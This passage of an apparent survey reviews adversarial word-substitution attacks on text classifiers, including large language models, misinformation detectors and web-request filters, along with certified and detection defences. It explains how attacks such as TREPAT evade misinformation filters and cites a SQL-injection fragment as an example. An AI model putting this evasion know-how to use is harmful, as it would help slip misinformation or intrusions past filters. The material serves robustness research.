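In a real network, each word has an interval for every number in its vector, and each layer turns the intervals it receives into new ones. The intervals don't record how the numbers are related. If a and b always have the same value, somewhere between 1 and 2, then a − b is always zero, but interval arithmetic uses only their separate ranges and puts the difference anywhere from −1 to 1. These errors grow from layer to layer, which makes the method hard to use on a deep model like BERT. Jia and colleagues worked with smaller networks, such as convolutional networks and LSTMs, and trained them to keep the worst end of the final interval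 on the correct side.

They took their permitted words from the neighbour lists of Alzantot and colleagues. Under the genetic attack, the best networks trained this way had 75% accuracy on both IMDB and SNLI. On IMDB, accuracy was 8% with ordinary training and 35% with training on altered texts. Certified accuracy can't be higher than accuracy under attack on the same texts, so their certified accuracy was at most 75%.

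The proof covers only the listed words. "Abysmal" is a synonym for "dreadful", but it isn't in the table. If it was rare in the training data and the classifier gives it a score of 0.5, "abysmal film" totals 0.6 and comes out positive, even though the certificate for "dreadful film" is still valid. A certificate for word-vector neighbours therefore gives no protection against unlisted words that PWWS takes from WordNet or that BERT-Attack generates with a language model.

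A longer list of substitutes covers more attacks but makes classification harder. Chiang and Lee found that most word-vector neighbours aren't synonyms. If "powerful" and "pompous" are on the same list, a classifier can be certified only if it gives both versions of a review the same label, even when the correct labels differ. This is one way certified training can reduce accuracy on ordinary texts.

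### Certificates by majority vote

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of a text, randomly replaces the words in each copy with related words, and takes a majority vote of the classifier's labels. The method treats the classifier as a black box, so it also works for BERT.

The proof works because two synonyms share most of their related words. Suppose the group for "dull" is dull, slow, boring, dreary and tedious. An attacker changes "dull" to "tedious", whose group is tedious, slow, boring, dreary and tiresome. The groups share four of their five words, so 80% of the random copies can be paired with identical copies from before the attack, and the attacker can change at most 20% of the votes. If "negative" had 85% of the votes, it keeps at least 65%, and the prediction stays the same.

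If the attacker changes two words with the same overlap, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the copies match. "Negative" could then lose 36 points and fall to 49%, so there is no certificate for two changes. This argument can't rule out an attack, though none may exist. If the attacker uses an unlisted word whose group has nothing in common with the original's, no copies match and there is no guarantee. In practice the vote share is an estimate from a large sample of copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

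Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) developed RanMASK, which does not need a synonym list. It hides a random selection of words in each copy of the text, so an altered word can affect a copy's vote only if it remains visible. They report certificates for more than half of AG News texts against any change to five words, and for more than half of SST-2 sentences against any change to two.

Voting can also help without a provable guarantee. *Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a defence that replaces words with random ones from the dataset, whether or not they are related to the originals. It classified 83.7% of adversarial reviews correctly, compared with 75.7% for an earlier defence that votes over random synonyms. These figures come from texts that PWWS, TextFooler and BAE had already produced, and an attacker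 who could query the defended classifier might find others that fool it.

### Certificates for edit distance

RanMASK can't handle insertions, because it assumes that the text keeps its length. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) deletes words instead of hiding them, so it can cover insertions, deletions and substitutions. Each edit changes a whole unit of text, such as a word.

Suppose the method deletes each word with probability p. An attacker's edit has no effect on a copy if the deletion removes the edited word. For r edits, this happens to all of them with probability pʳ, so the attacker can change at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes. If the winning label has a share μ, it keeps its majority when

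μ − (1 − pʳ) > 0.5

The table gives the consequences for a 43-word news item.

| Chance of deleting each word | Average words left | Vote share needed for one edit | Most edits it can ever certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21.5 | impossible | 0 |
| 80% | 8.6 | over 70% | 3 |
| 90% | 4.3 | over 60% | 6 |
| 95% | 2.2 | over 55% | 13 |

The more edits a developer wants to certify against, the fewer words the classifier receives. Four words may be enough to identify the topic of a news item, but they often aren't enough to identify the opinion in a review, so accuracy on unaltered texts falls. Huang and colleagues report that CERT-ED beat RanMASK on four of five datasets, in both accuracy and the number of altered texts its certificates cover. It also improved robustness in 38 of 50 tests with actual attacks.

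Voting runs the classifier many times for every text, while the method in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025), by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, runs it only once. It uses convolutional classifiers whose scores can change by at most a known amount with each character edit. If one edit can reduce the correct label's lead by at most 1 and the lead is 2.5, two edits cannot change the label. On AG News, they certified 38.80% of texts against one character edit and 13.93% against two. Charmer, a character attack from 2024, needed an average of 3.68 edits to fool BERT on the same dataset. The classifiers differ, but the proofs cover fewer edits than a good attack uses.

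Certificates for arbitrary edits can also guarantee wrong labels, a problem that synonym lists mostly avoid. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels "This film is good" as positive and has a certificate for any one-word edit to that sentence. It must then also label "This film is not good" as positive, because inserting "not" is a one-word edit. This matters much less for news topics, where one word seldom changes the correct label.

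### Detecting altered texts

A developer can also try to detect attacks without changing the classifier. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) is based on the idea that adversarial texts lie close to a decision boundary, where the model is unstable. Its detector ranks the words of a text by the classifier's gradients, masks the top 20 one at a time, and measures how far each mask moves the text's vector. A small recurrent network uses these movements and the importance scores to decide whether the text is adversarial. On average, masking a word moved the vector of an adversarial text about twice as far as that of an unaltered one (cosine distance 0.028 versus 0.014).

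Tests of the detector on RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a related transformer, used equal numbers of unaltered texts and successful attacks. Detection accuracy averaged 88.5% over the 18 combinations of model, dataset and attack. It ranged from 85.9% to 91.9% against TextFooler. BERT-Attack was harder to detect, with accuracy below 85% in five of six tests and as low as 75.5% for DeBERTa on IMDB.

The main results include no false-positive rate, but the extended version, *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), gives precision and recall for a variant that ranks words by a slower gradient method. These figures imply that the variant flagged between 19% and 27% of unaltered texts in tests with RoBERTa, AG News and TextFooler. The standard method was more accurate in the same setting, at 88.7%, so with equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts, its false-positive and miss rates averaged 11.3%.

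Such false-positive rates are a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 incoming texts are adversarial. The variant's most sensitive setting, with 92% recall and a 27% false-positive rate, would catch about nine of them and raise about 270 false alarms.

Tuck and Verma did not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could discard any candidate that the detector flags. The test set contains only attacks that were not designed to avoid detection, so the detector's accuracy on it is probably an upper limit on its accuracy against someone trying to evade it.

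### Does protection carry over to other attacks?

The same detector did worse on an attack it had not been trained on, but how much worse depended on the training attack. When Tuck and Verma trained it on TextFooler, its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 0.904 on TextFooler and 0.839 on BERT-Attack. When it was trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings, its F1 was 0.943 on DeepWordBug and 0.649 on BERT-Attack.

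*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studied the question for adversarial training. Instead of classifiers, it used models that score texts for search engines or rate chatbot answers, and the attacker tries to give a bad text a higher score than a good one. The table shows results for rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. None of the training methods used this word-swap attack, which takes its substitutes from a masked language model, much as BERT-Attack does.

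| Training against | Success of word swaps (average steps) | Success of inserting an unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% |
| Typos and simple word edits | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% |
| Small shifts in token vectors | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 95.9% (83) | 0.2% |
| All four | 92.4% (116) | 0.3% |

Training against one kind of small edit gave some protection against another. Even training on typos and simple word edits forced the attacker to make about 30% more changes. But this training did nothing against inserted sentences, and training against inserted sentences made word-swap attacks slightly easier. Protection carried over more in reward models, which rate chatbot answers, where training against inserted text raised the average number of word swaps needed from 49 to 74. Combining the training methods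 gave the broadest protection, and the reranker trained this way was also slightly better at its ordinary task.

The high success rates are partly due to the size of the search. The attacker could make up to 512 rounds of changes, testing 256 candidates in each, and didn't have to preserve the text's meaning. Tamber and colleagues found that smaller searches made the models look more robust than they were. TextFooler typically stops after a few hundred queries, so when adversarial training lowers its success rate, a longer search might still succeed on some of the texts it fails on.

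## Larger models and applied classifiers, 2023 to 2026

Most of the results so far come from BERT, a 2018 model, and from reviews or news items that nobody has much reason to disguise. Since 2023, several groups have run the same attacks on larger language models and on classifiers that people try to evade, such as misinformation filters and systems that screen web traffic. The attacks still work on models with billions of parameters, but their success depends heavily on the task and the number of queries the attacker can make.

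### When the classifier is a generative model

A developer can fine-tune a large language model as a classifier, just as with BERT. TextFooler and similar attacks then work the same way as they do on BERT. Alternatively, the developer can leave the model unchanged, put the text into a prompt such as "Is this review positive or negative?", and read the label from the answer.

A prompted model still computes a probability for every possible next token, including "positive" and "negative". The attacker can use these probabilities as scores if the service reveals them, but needs a hard-label attack if it returns only the answer.

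The developer can also ask the model to write down its confidence, but the written number may be too coarse to show small changes. If a model gives its confidence in steps of 5%, it may write "95%" both before and after a synonym lowers the underlying probability from 0.97 to 0.96. TextFooler would then reject the synonym, because it keeps a replacement only if the score falls. Its importance ranking would also be full of ties. If the model picks its words partly at random, the same text can get different labels on different tries, so the attacker has to repeat queries to tell whether a replacement changed the label or the change was due to chance.

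Each query to a larger model also requires more computation. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 64 times as much as the smaller BERT. TextFooler's average of 1,134 queries for a 215-word IMDB review amounts to about 244,000 words of input, and a prompted model must also process its instructions with every query.

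Hiding the scores doesn't make a large model safe. SEP-Attack and OASIS see only labels, and both often fooled large language models.

### Attacks on misinformation detectors

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation detectors. It covers four tasks, each with two labels and 400 to 416 texts to attack:

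- Propaganda: does a sentence from a news article use a propaganda technique?
- Fact checking: does the evidence from Wikipedia support a claim or refute it?
- Rumours: does a Twitter thread start from a rumour?
- Biased news: does an article come from a highly partisan source?

The target models were an LSTM, BERT, and the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Google's open language model. Przybyła and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and Gemma for each task. The attacker sees the label and a score, and can make any number of queries.

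BODEGA scores each altered text by multiplying three numbers:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same, on a scale from 0 to 1. Character similarity is

1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

In a hypothetical example from the paper, someone replaces "approaching" with "coming" in "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" This takes 7 character edits in a text of 67 characters, so the character similarity is 0.90. If the label changed and the BLEURT score were 0.90 (an invented figure), the attack would score 1 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. The benchmark averages the scores over all texts, counting failed attacks as zero.

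This avoids having to choose a similarity threshold, which has a large effect on the success rates of other attacks. But the character term penalises a good synonym for being spelt differently and barely penalises a typo. The table shows the results for TextFooler and BERT-Attack, averaged over the four target models.

| Task | Attack | Labels changed | Semantic | Character | BODEGA score | Queries |
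|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | TextFooler | 72% | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 62 |
| Propaganda | BERT-Attack | 72% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 76 |
| Fact checking | TextFooler | 70% | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 110 |
| Fact checking | BERT-Attack | 83% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 153 |
| Rumours | TextFooler | 46% | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 654 |
| Rumours | BERT-Attack | 62% | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 860 |
| Biased news | TextFooler | 77% | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 793 |
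| Biased news | BERT-Attack | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 910 |

BERT-Attack had the highest score of the eight attacks on every task except propaganda, where the genetic search reached 0.49 but used 887 queries per sentence. DeepWordBug's misspellings kept the texts more similar to the originals but changed only 19% to 33% of the labels.

The column of changed labels includes cases where the attack turned a wrong label into the right one, so it isn't a success rate in the usual sense. Such cases could be fairly common on three of the four tasks, where BERT's F1 was only 0.64 to 0.75, compared with 0.94 on fact checking.

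Rumour threads were the hardest to attack, perhaps because each of their many posts gives the classifier some evidence. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, report a more extreme case. Their greedy word-swap attack on a RoBERTa detector of machine-written text found no worthwhile substitution in 49 of 50 samples.

For each task, Przybyła and colleagues also read the 20 texts with the highest BODEGA scores that BERT-Attack had produced against the LSTM. They judged that 82.5% of the 80 texts still carried the original message. The failures were mostly in rumours (8 of 20) and fact checking (5 of 20), where a changed name or number can make a true claim false. Since these were the highest-scoring texts, the share that kept the message is probably lower among all successful attacks. The judgement is also fairly generous, since the paper counts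 a change from "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left" as a good adversarial example, although it reverses how the clause relates to the rest of the sentence.

In 2024, the organisers of a shared task used BODEGA to compare attacks from several teams, and added a fifth task to it on COVID-19 misinformation. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes one entry, which combined several existing attacks. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) report in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* that automatic similarity measures agreed poorly with human judgement in that contest. BODEGA scores are therefore better for rough comparisons than for deciding whether an altered text would still mislead readers.

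### Does a larger model resist better?

According to the BODEGA paper's abstract, modern large language models are often more vulnerable than smaller ones, with attacks on Gemma up to 27% more successful than on BERT. The 27% is a relative difference on one task, fact checking, where the best attack scored 0.52 against the larger Gemma model and 0.41 against BERT. It comes from the targeted version of the test, in which the attacker starts only with non-credible texts that the classifier caught and tries to make the classifier label them credible.

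The table gives the highest score that any of the eight attacks achieved, with untargeted results before targeted ones. The last column is the unweighted mean of the four tasks.

| Target model | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours | Biased news | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.32 / 0.62 | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.20 / 0.39 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.46 / 0.47 |
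| Gemma 2B | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.48 / 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.21 / 0.44 | 0.45 / 0.31 | 0.42 / 0.45 |

The LSTM was clearly the easiest to fool. Among the other three models, size made no consistent difference. In the targeted tests, attacks on the larger Gemma scored higher than attacks on BERT on three tasks, but only a little over half as high on biased news. On average, the larger Gemma resisted attacks slightly better than BERT in both versions of the tests. Many of the gaps are too small to mean much, especially in the targeted tests, where fewer than a third of the propaganda sentences and about a third of the rumour threads belong to the non-credible class.

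These results suggest that a larger model isn't automatically safer, but they don't show that larger models are worse, and they don't cover models much larger than 7 billion parameters. Charmer's success against Llama 2 and Vicuna, which are from the same generation of models, also suggests that greater size doesn't guarantee safety.

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report much larger differences. TextFooler succeeded on 93.75% of the texts it attacked against BERT, but on none against RoBERTa or Flan-T5, a small generative model from Google. However, the samples are tiny, and the models classified poorly even before the attack. BERT labelled only 48 of 100 film-review sentences correctly, about what guessing would achieve with two labels. RoBERTa's 0% comes from seven attacked texts, because it had already misclassified the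 other 13 of 20. With no successes in seven tries, the true success rate could still be as high as 35% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

The paper also gives RoBERTa's original accuracy as 35% in one table and 20% in another, and describes testing it on question answering instead of film reviews. An attack on a classifier that gave every text the same label would also have a success rate of 0%. The test therefore provides no useful evidence about which of these models is more robust.

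### Rephrasings written by language models

An attacker can also use a language model to write the changes. In the BODEGA tests, an older model that paraphrased whole texts changed 82% of the labels on news articles, but its output had an average semantic score of 0.09, so little of the original meaning was left. PromptAttack gets the target model to write the adversarial text itself, which isn't possible with a content filter that only returns a decision.

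TREPAT, the attack that Przybyła and colleagues proposed in 2024, breaks the paraphrases into small pieces:

1. Split the text into sentences or long phrases.
2. Ask a language model for five rephrasings of each.
3. Compare each rephrasing with the original and separate out the individual changes.
4. Submit versions with one change each, keep the five that lower the original label's score most, and add further changes to those until the label flips.

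In one example, the model rephrased "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". This gives three changes that can be used independently: "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease". TextFooler replaces one word at a time, so it couldn't make the first two changes in a single step.

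Przybyła and colleagues limited each attack to 50 queries per text, based on estimates that social media sites allow between 10 and 100 posts a day. They compared TREPAT with BERT-Attack and with a version of it that replaces words in random order instead of ranking them. The table shows the share of labels changed, with the semantic score in brackets. "Whole rephrasings" is a simpler version of TREPAT that submits each rephrasing without separating the changes.

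| Target and task (average words) | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack, random order | TREPAT | TREPAT, whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, propaganda (24) | 34.6% (0.72) | 34.6% (0.71) | 38.7% (0.71) | 56.3% (0.54) |
| BERT, fact checking (41) | 30.9% (0.76) | 16.8% (0.75) | 44.4% (0.82) | 64.4% (0.73) |
| BERT, rumours (320) | 5.3% (0.53) | 6.3% (0.48) | 14.2% (0.87) | 17.1% (0.69) |
| BERT, biased news (709) | 0% | 11.0% (0.67) | 18.5% (0.94) | 30.0% (0.90) |
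| Gemma 7B, propaganda | 36.3% (0.74) | 36.3% (0.73) | 39.2% (0.72) | 74.8% (0.41) |
| Gemma 7B, fact checking | 33.1% (0.76) | 20.5% (0.74) | 34.1% (0.80) | 54.8% (0.69) |
| Gemma 7B, rumours | 7.2% (0.52) | 11.3% (0.46) | 18.3% (0.86) | 21.9% (0.71) |
| Gemma 7B, biased news | 0% | 20.0% (0.68) | 12.8% (0.94) | 23.3% (0.92) |

BERT-Attack failed on every news article because it ran out of queries while ranking the words. TREPAT needs no ranking, which seems to explain much of its advantage on long texts. When Przybyła and colleagues raised the limit from 50 to 250 queries, BeamAttack, a word-replacement attack that had done poorly at the lower limit, overtook TREPAT. The limit doesn't count the computation needed to generate the rephrasings, which the attacker does on their own machine. This doesn't necessarily require a large model. In a preliminary comparison of six language models, the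 smallest, with 1 billion parameters, gave the best results on rumours and biased news.

These tests do not directly compare a language model with a word list, because the rival attacks all take their substitutes from masked language models. The tests also did not hold meaning constant. They came closest on propaganda, where TREPAT and BERT-Attack had almost the same semantic scores against BERT. TREPAT changed 38.7% of the labels and BERT-Attack 34.6%, a difference of 17 sentences out of 416, which could be chance. On fact checking against BERT, TREPAT did much better on both measures.

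The semantic scores on long texts probably exaggerate TREPAT's lead. The random-order version of BERT-Attack changed only about 0.6% of the characters in the news articles, or roughly five words in an average-length article. BODEGA averages the semantic score over sentences, so the average should have stayed well above 0.67 even if every affected sentence scored zero. Something other than the replaced words must have lowered it, perhaps a difference in how the two attacks handle line breaks or sentence boundaries.

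The human judgements, which don't depend on BLEURT, also favour TREPAT. Two linguists compared 350 pairs of altered texts, each with one from TREPAT and one from the best rival attack on that task and target. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's text as closer in meaning 64% of the time on propaganda, 66% on fact checking, 69% on rumours and 75% on biased news. They were much less consistent about which text sounded more natural, and on fact checking they preferred the rival's text 60% of the time. These judgements are relative, so they don't show how many of TREPAT's texts kept their original meaning.

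The examples suggest why the linguists preferred TREPAT's outputs. BERT-Attack changed "an american 1986 film" to "an american 1987 film", which makes the claim false, so a fact-checking classifier should change its label. TREPAT produced "an american 1986 american movie", which is clumsy but still true. However, TREPAT's language model tended to replace crude or offensive wording with euphemisms that didn't suit the text, a drawback when attacking filters for heated political content.

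TREPAT still needs the classifier's score. Przybyła and colleagues point out that a real user would normally see only whether the platform had rejected the post. They say they kept the score requirement deliberately so that a filter's owners could use the attack but outsiders couldn't.

### Web requests

Replacing a word with a clumsy synonym preserves a review's meaning but may change what a computer command does. *WADBERT* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a classifier that labels the requests a browser sends to a website as benign or malicious. A malicious request might contain a fragment of database code in a password field. WADBERT uses one BERT-style encoder for the web address and another for the values the user submits. Its accuracy was 99.71% on the CSIC2010 dataset and 99.44% on SR-BH2020.

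Luo and colleagues then tested it against four score-based attacks and a version of A2T, which uses gradients. Each cell gives the CSIC2010 result first and the SR-BH2020 result second.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | USE similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 15.8% / 18.6% | 7.1% / 2.0% | 0.92 / 0.96 | 52 / 96 |
| BERT-Attack | 16.6% / 26.5% | 8.3% / 2.7% | 0.92 / 0.97 | 108 / 178 |
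| BAE-R | 20.7% / 22.9% | 8.3% / 2.5% | 0.87 / 0.96 | 19 / 139 |
| CLARE | 24.5% / 31.3% | 36.8% / 28.5% | 0.84 / 0.96 | 21 / 150 |
| A2T (white-box) | 35.1% / 36.3% | 10.8% / 4.4% | 0.86 / 0.96 | 7 / 57 |

TextFooler did far worse here than on reviews, where it usually fools BERT more than 80% of the time. One likely reason is that web requests consist largely of codes, symbols and field names, and a table of English synonyms has few replacements for these. Luo and colleagues didn't run these attacks on other web-attack detectors, so the low success rates may reflect the kind of text more than the design of WADBERT.

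Even these rates probably overstate the danger. Luo and colleagues warn that high similarity doesn't guarantee that an altered request is still valid or still does what the attacker wanted. For example, an intruder may add "or 'a'='a'" to a password so that the database's check is always true. If an attack replaces "or" with "and", the text hardly changes, but the check passes only if the password is correct. The classifier may then label the request benign, and the attack counts as a success even though the request no longer breaks in. Success rates over both classes also include benign requests altered to look malicious, which doesn't help an intruder.

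A fairer test would use changes certain to leave the request working. Luo and colleagues reversed the order of the submitted values, which they treat as having no effect on what the request does. WADBERT ignores this order by design, so its results stayed the same, while the F1 of six other detectors fell by 2.5 to 11.4 points. Reordering would not help an intruder much, though, because most of the new errors were false alarms. The share of malicious requests that each detector caught fell by at most five points, and for some it rose slightly.

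### Bangla

TextFooler's word vectors, stop-word list and part-of-speech tagger are made for English. *destroR* tests TextFooler and BAE on sentiment classifiers for Bangla, using four datasets of social media posts, comments and news articles. It replaces the usual English sentence encoder with LaBSE, a multilingual one, and requires a similarity of at least 0.7. The paper doesn't specify what replaced TextFooler's English word vectors, although TextFooler's performance depends heavily on them.

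The success rates below are averages over the datasets and three kinds of adversarial training.

| Target model | Languages in pre-training | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BanglishBERT | Mainly Bangla, including mixed Bangla and English | 39.6% | 64.2% |
| BanglaBERT | Mainly Bangla | 37.4% | 58.6% |
| IndicBERTv2 | Indian languages | 33.0% | 57.7% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | About 100 languages | 29.9% | 50.5% |
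| MuRIL | Indian languages | 20.6% | 40.2% |

BAE succeeded more often than TextFooler against every model. Garg and Ramakrishnan had mostly found the opposite in English for BAE's replacement-only version. The difference may arise because a masked language model trained on Bangla text can produce replacement words even where good synonym lists don't exist. But it can also produce words with the opposite meaning. No human readers checked the altered texts, and LaBSE can overrate the similarity of very short Bangla texts, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Some of BAE's additional successes may therefore be texts whose sentiment really changed.

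The models trained mainly on Bangla were the easiest to fool with these two attacks, and MuRIL was the hardest. The paper suggests that MuRIL's larger vocabulary of word pieces makes it less dependent on individual tokens, but it didn't test this. All the results come from a single training run per setting.

All the models in the table had been adversarially trained, and there are no matching figures for the same models without that training. The rates therefore don't show how much the training helped, and they can't be compared directly with those for undefended English classifiers. Training on altered texts from all the attack families gave the lowest attack success rates, but they were only slightly lower than with training on paraphrases alone. BAE's rate fell from 56.2% to 51.7%, and TextFooler's from 33.5% to 30.9%.

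The paper's own word-replacement attack, which masks important words and fills the gaps with suggestions from XLM-RoBERTa, gave inconsistent results. In an earlier test on an undefended BanglaBERT classifier, it succeeded on 26% to 31% of texts, but against the adversarially trained models it succeeded on only 0.2%. The paper attributes the low rate to poor suggestions from XLM-RoBERTa, but the same model supplied them in both tests. Adversarial training may explain some of the drop, though TextFooler and BAE still succeeded much more often against the adversarially trained models, so a difference in how the two tests ran the attack seems at least as likely an explanation.
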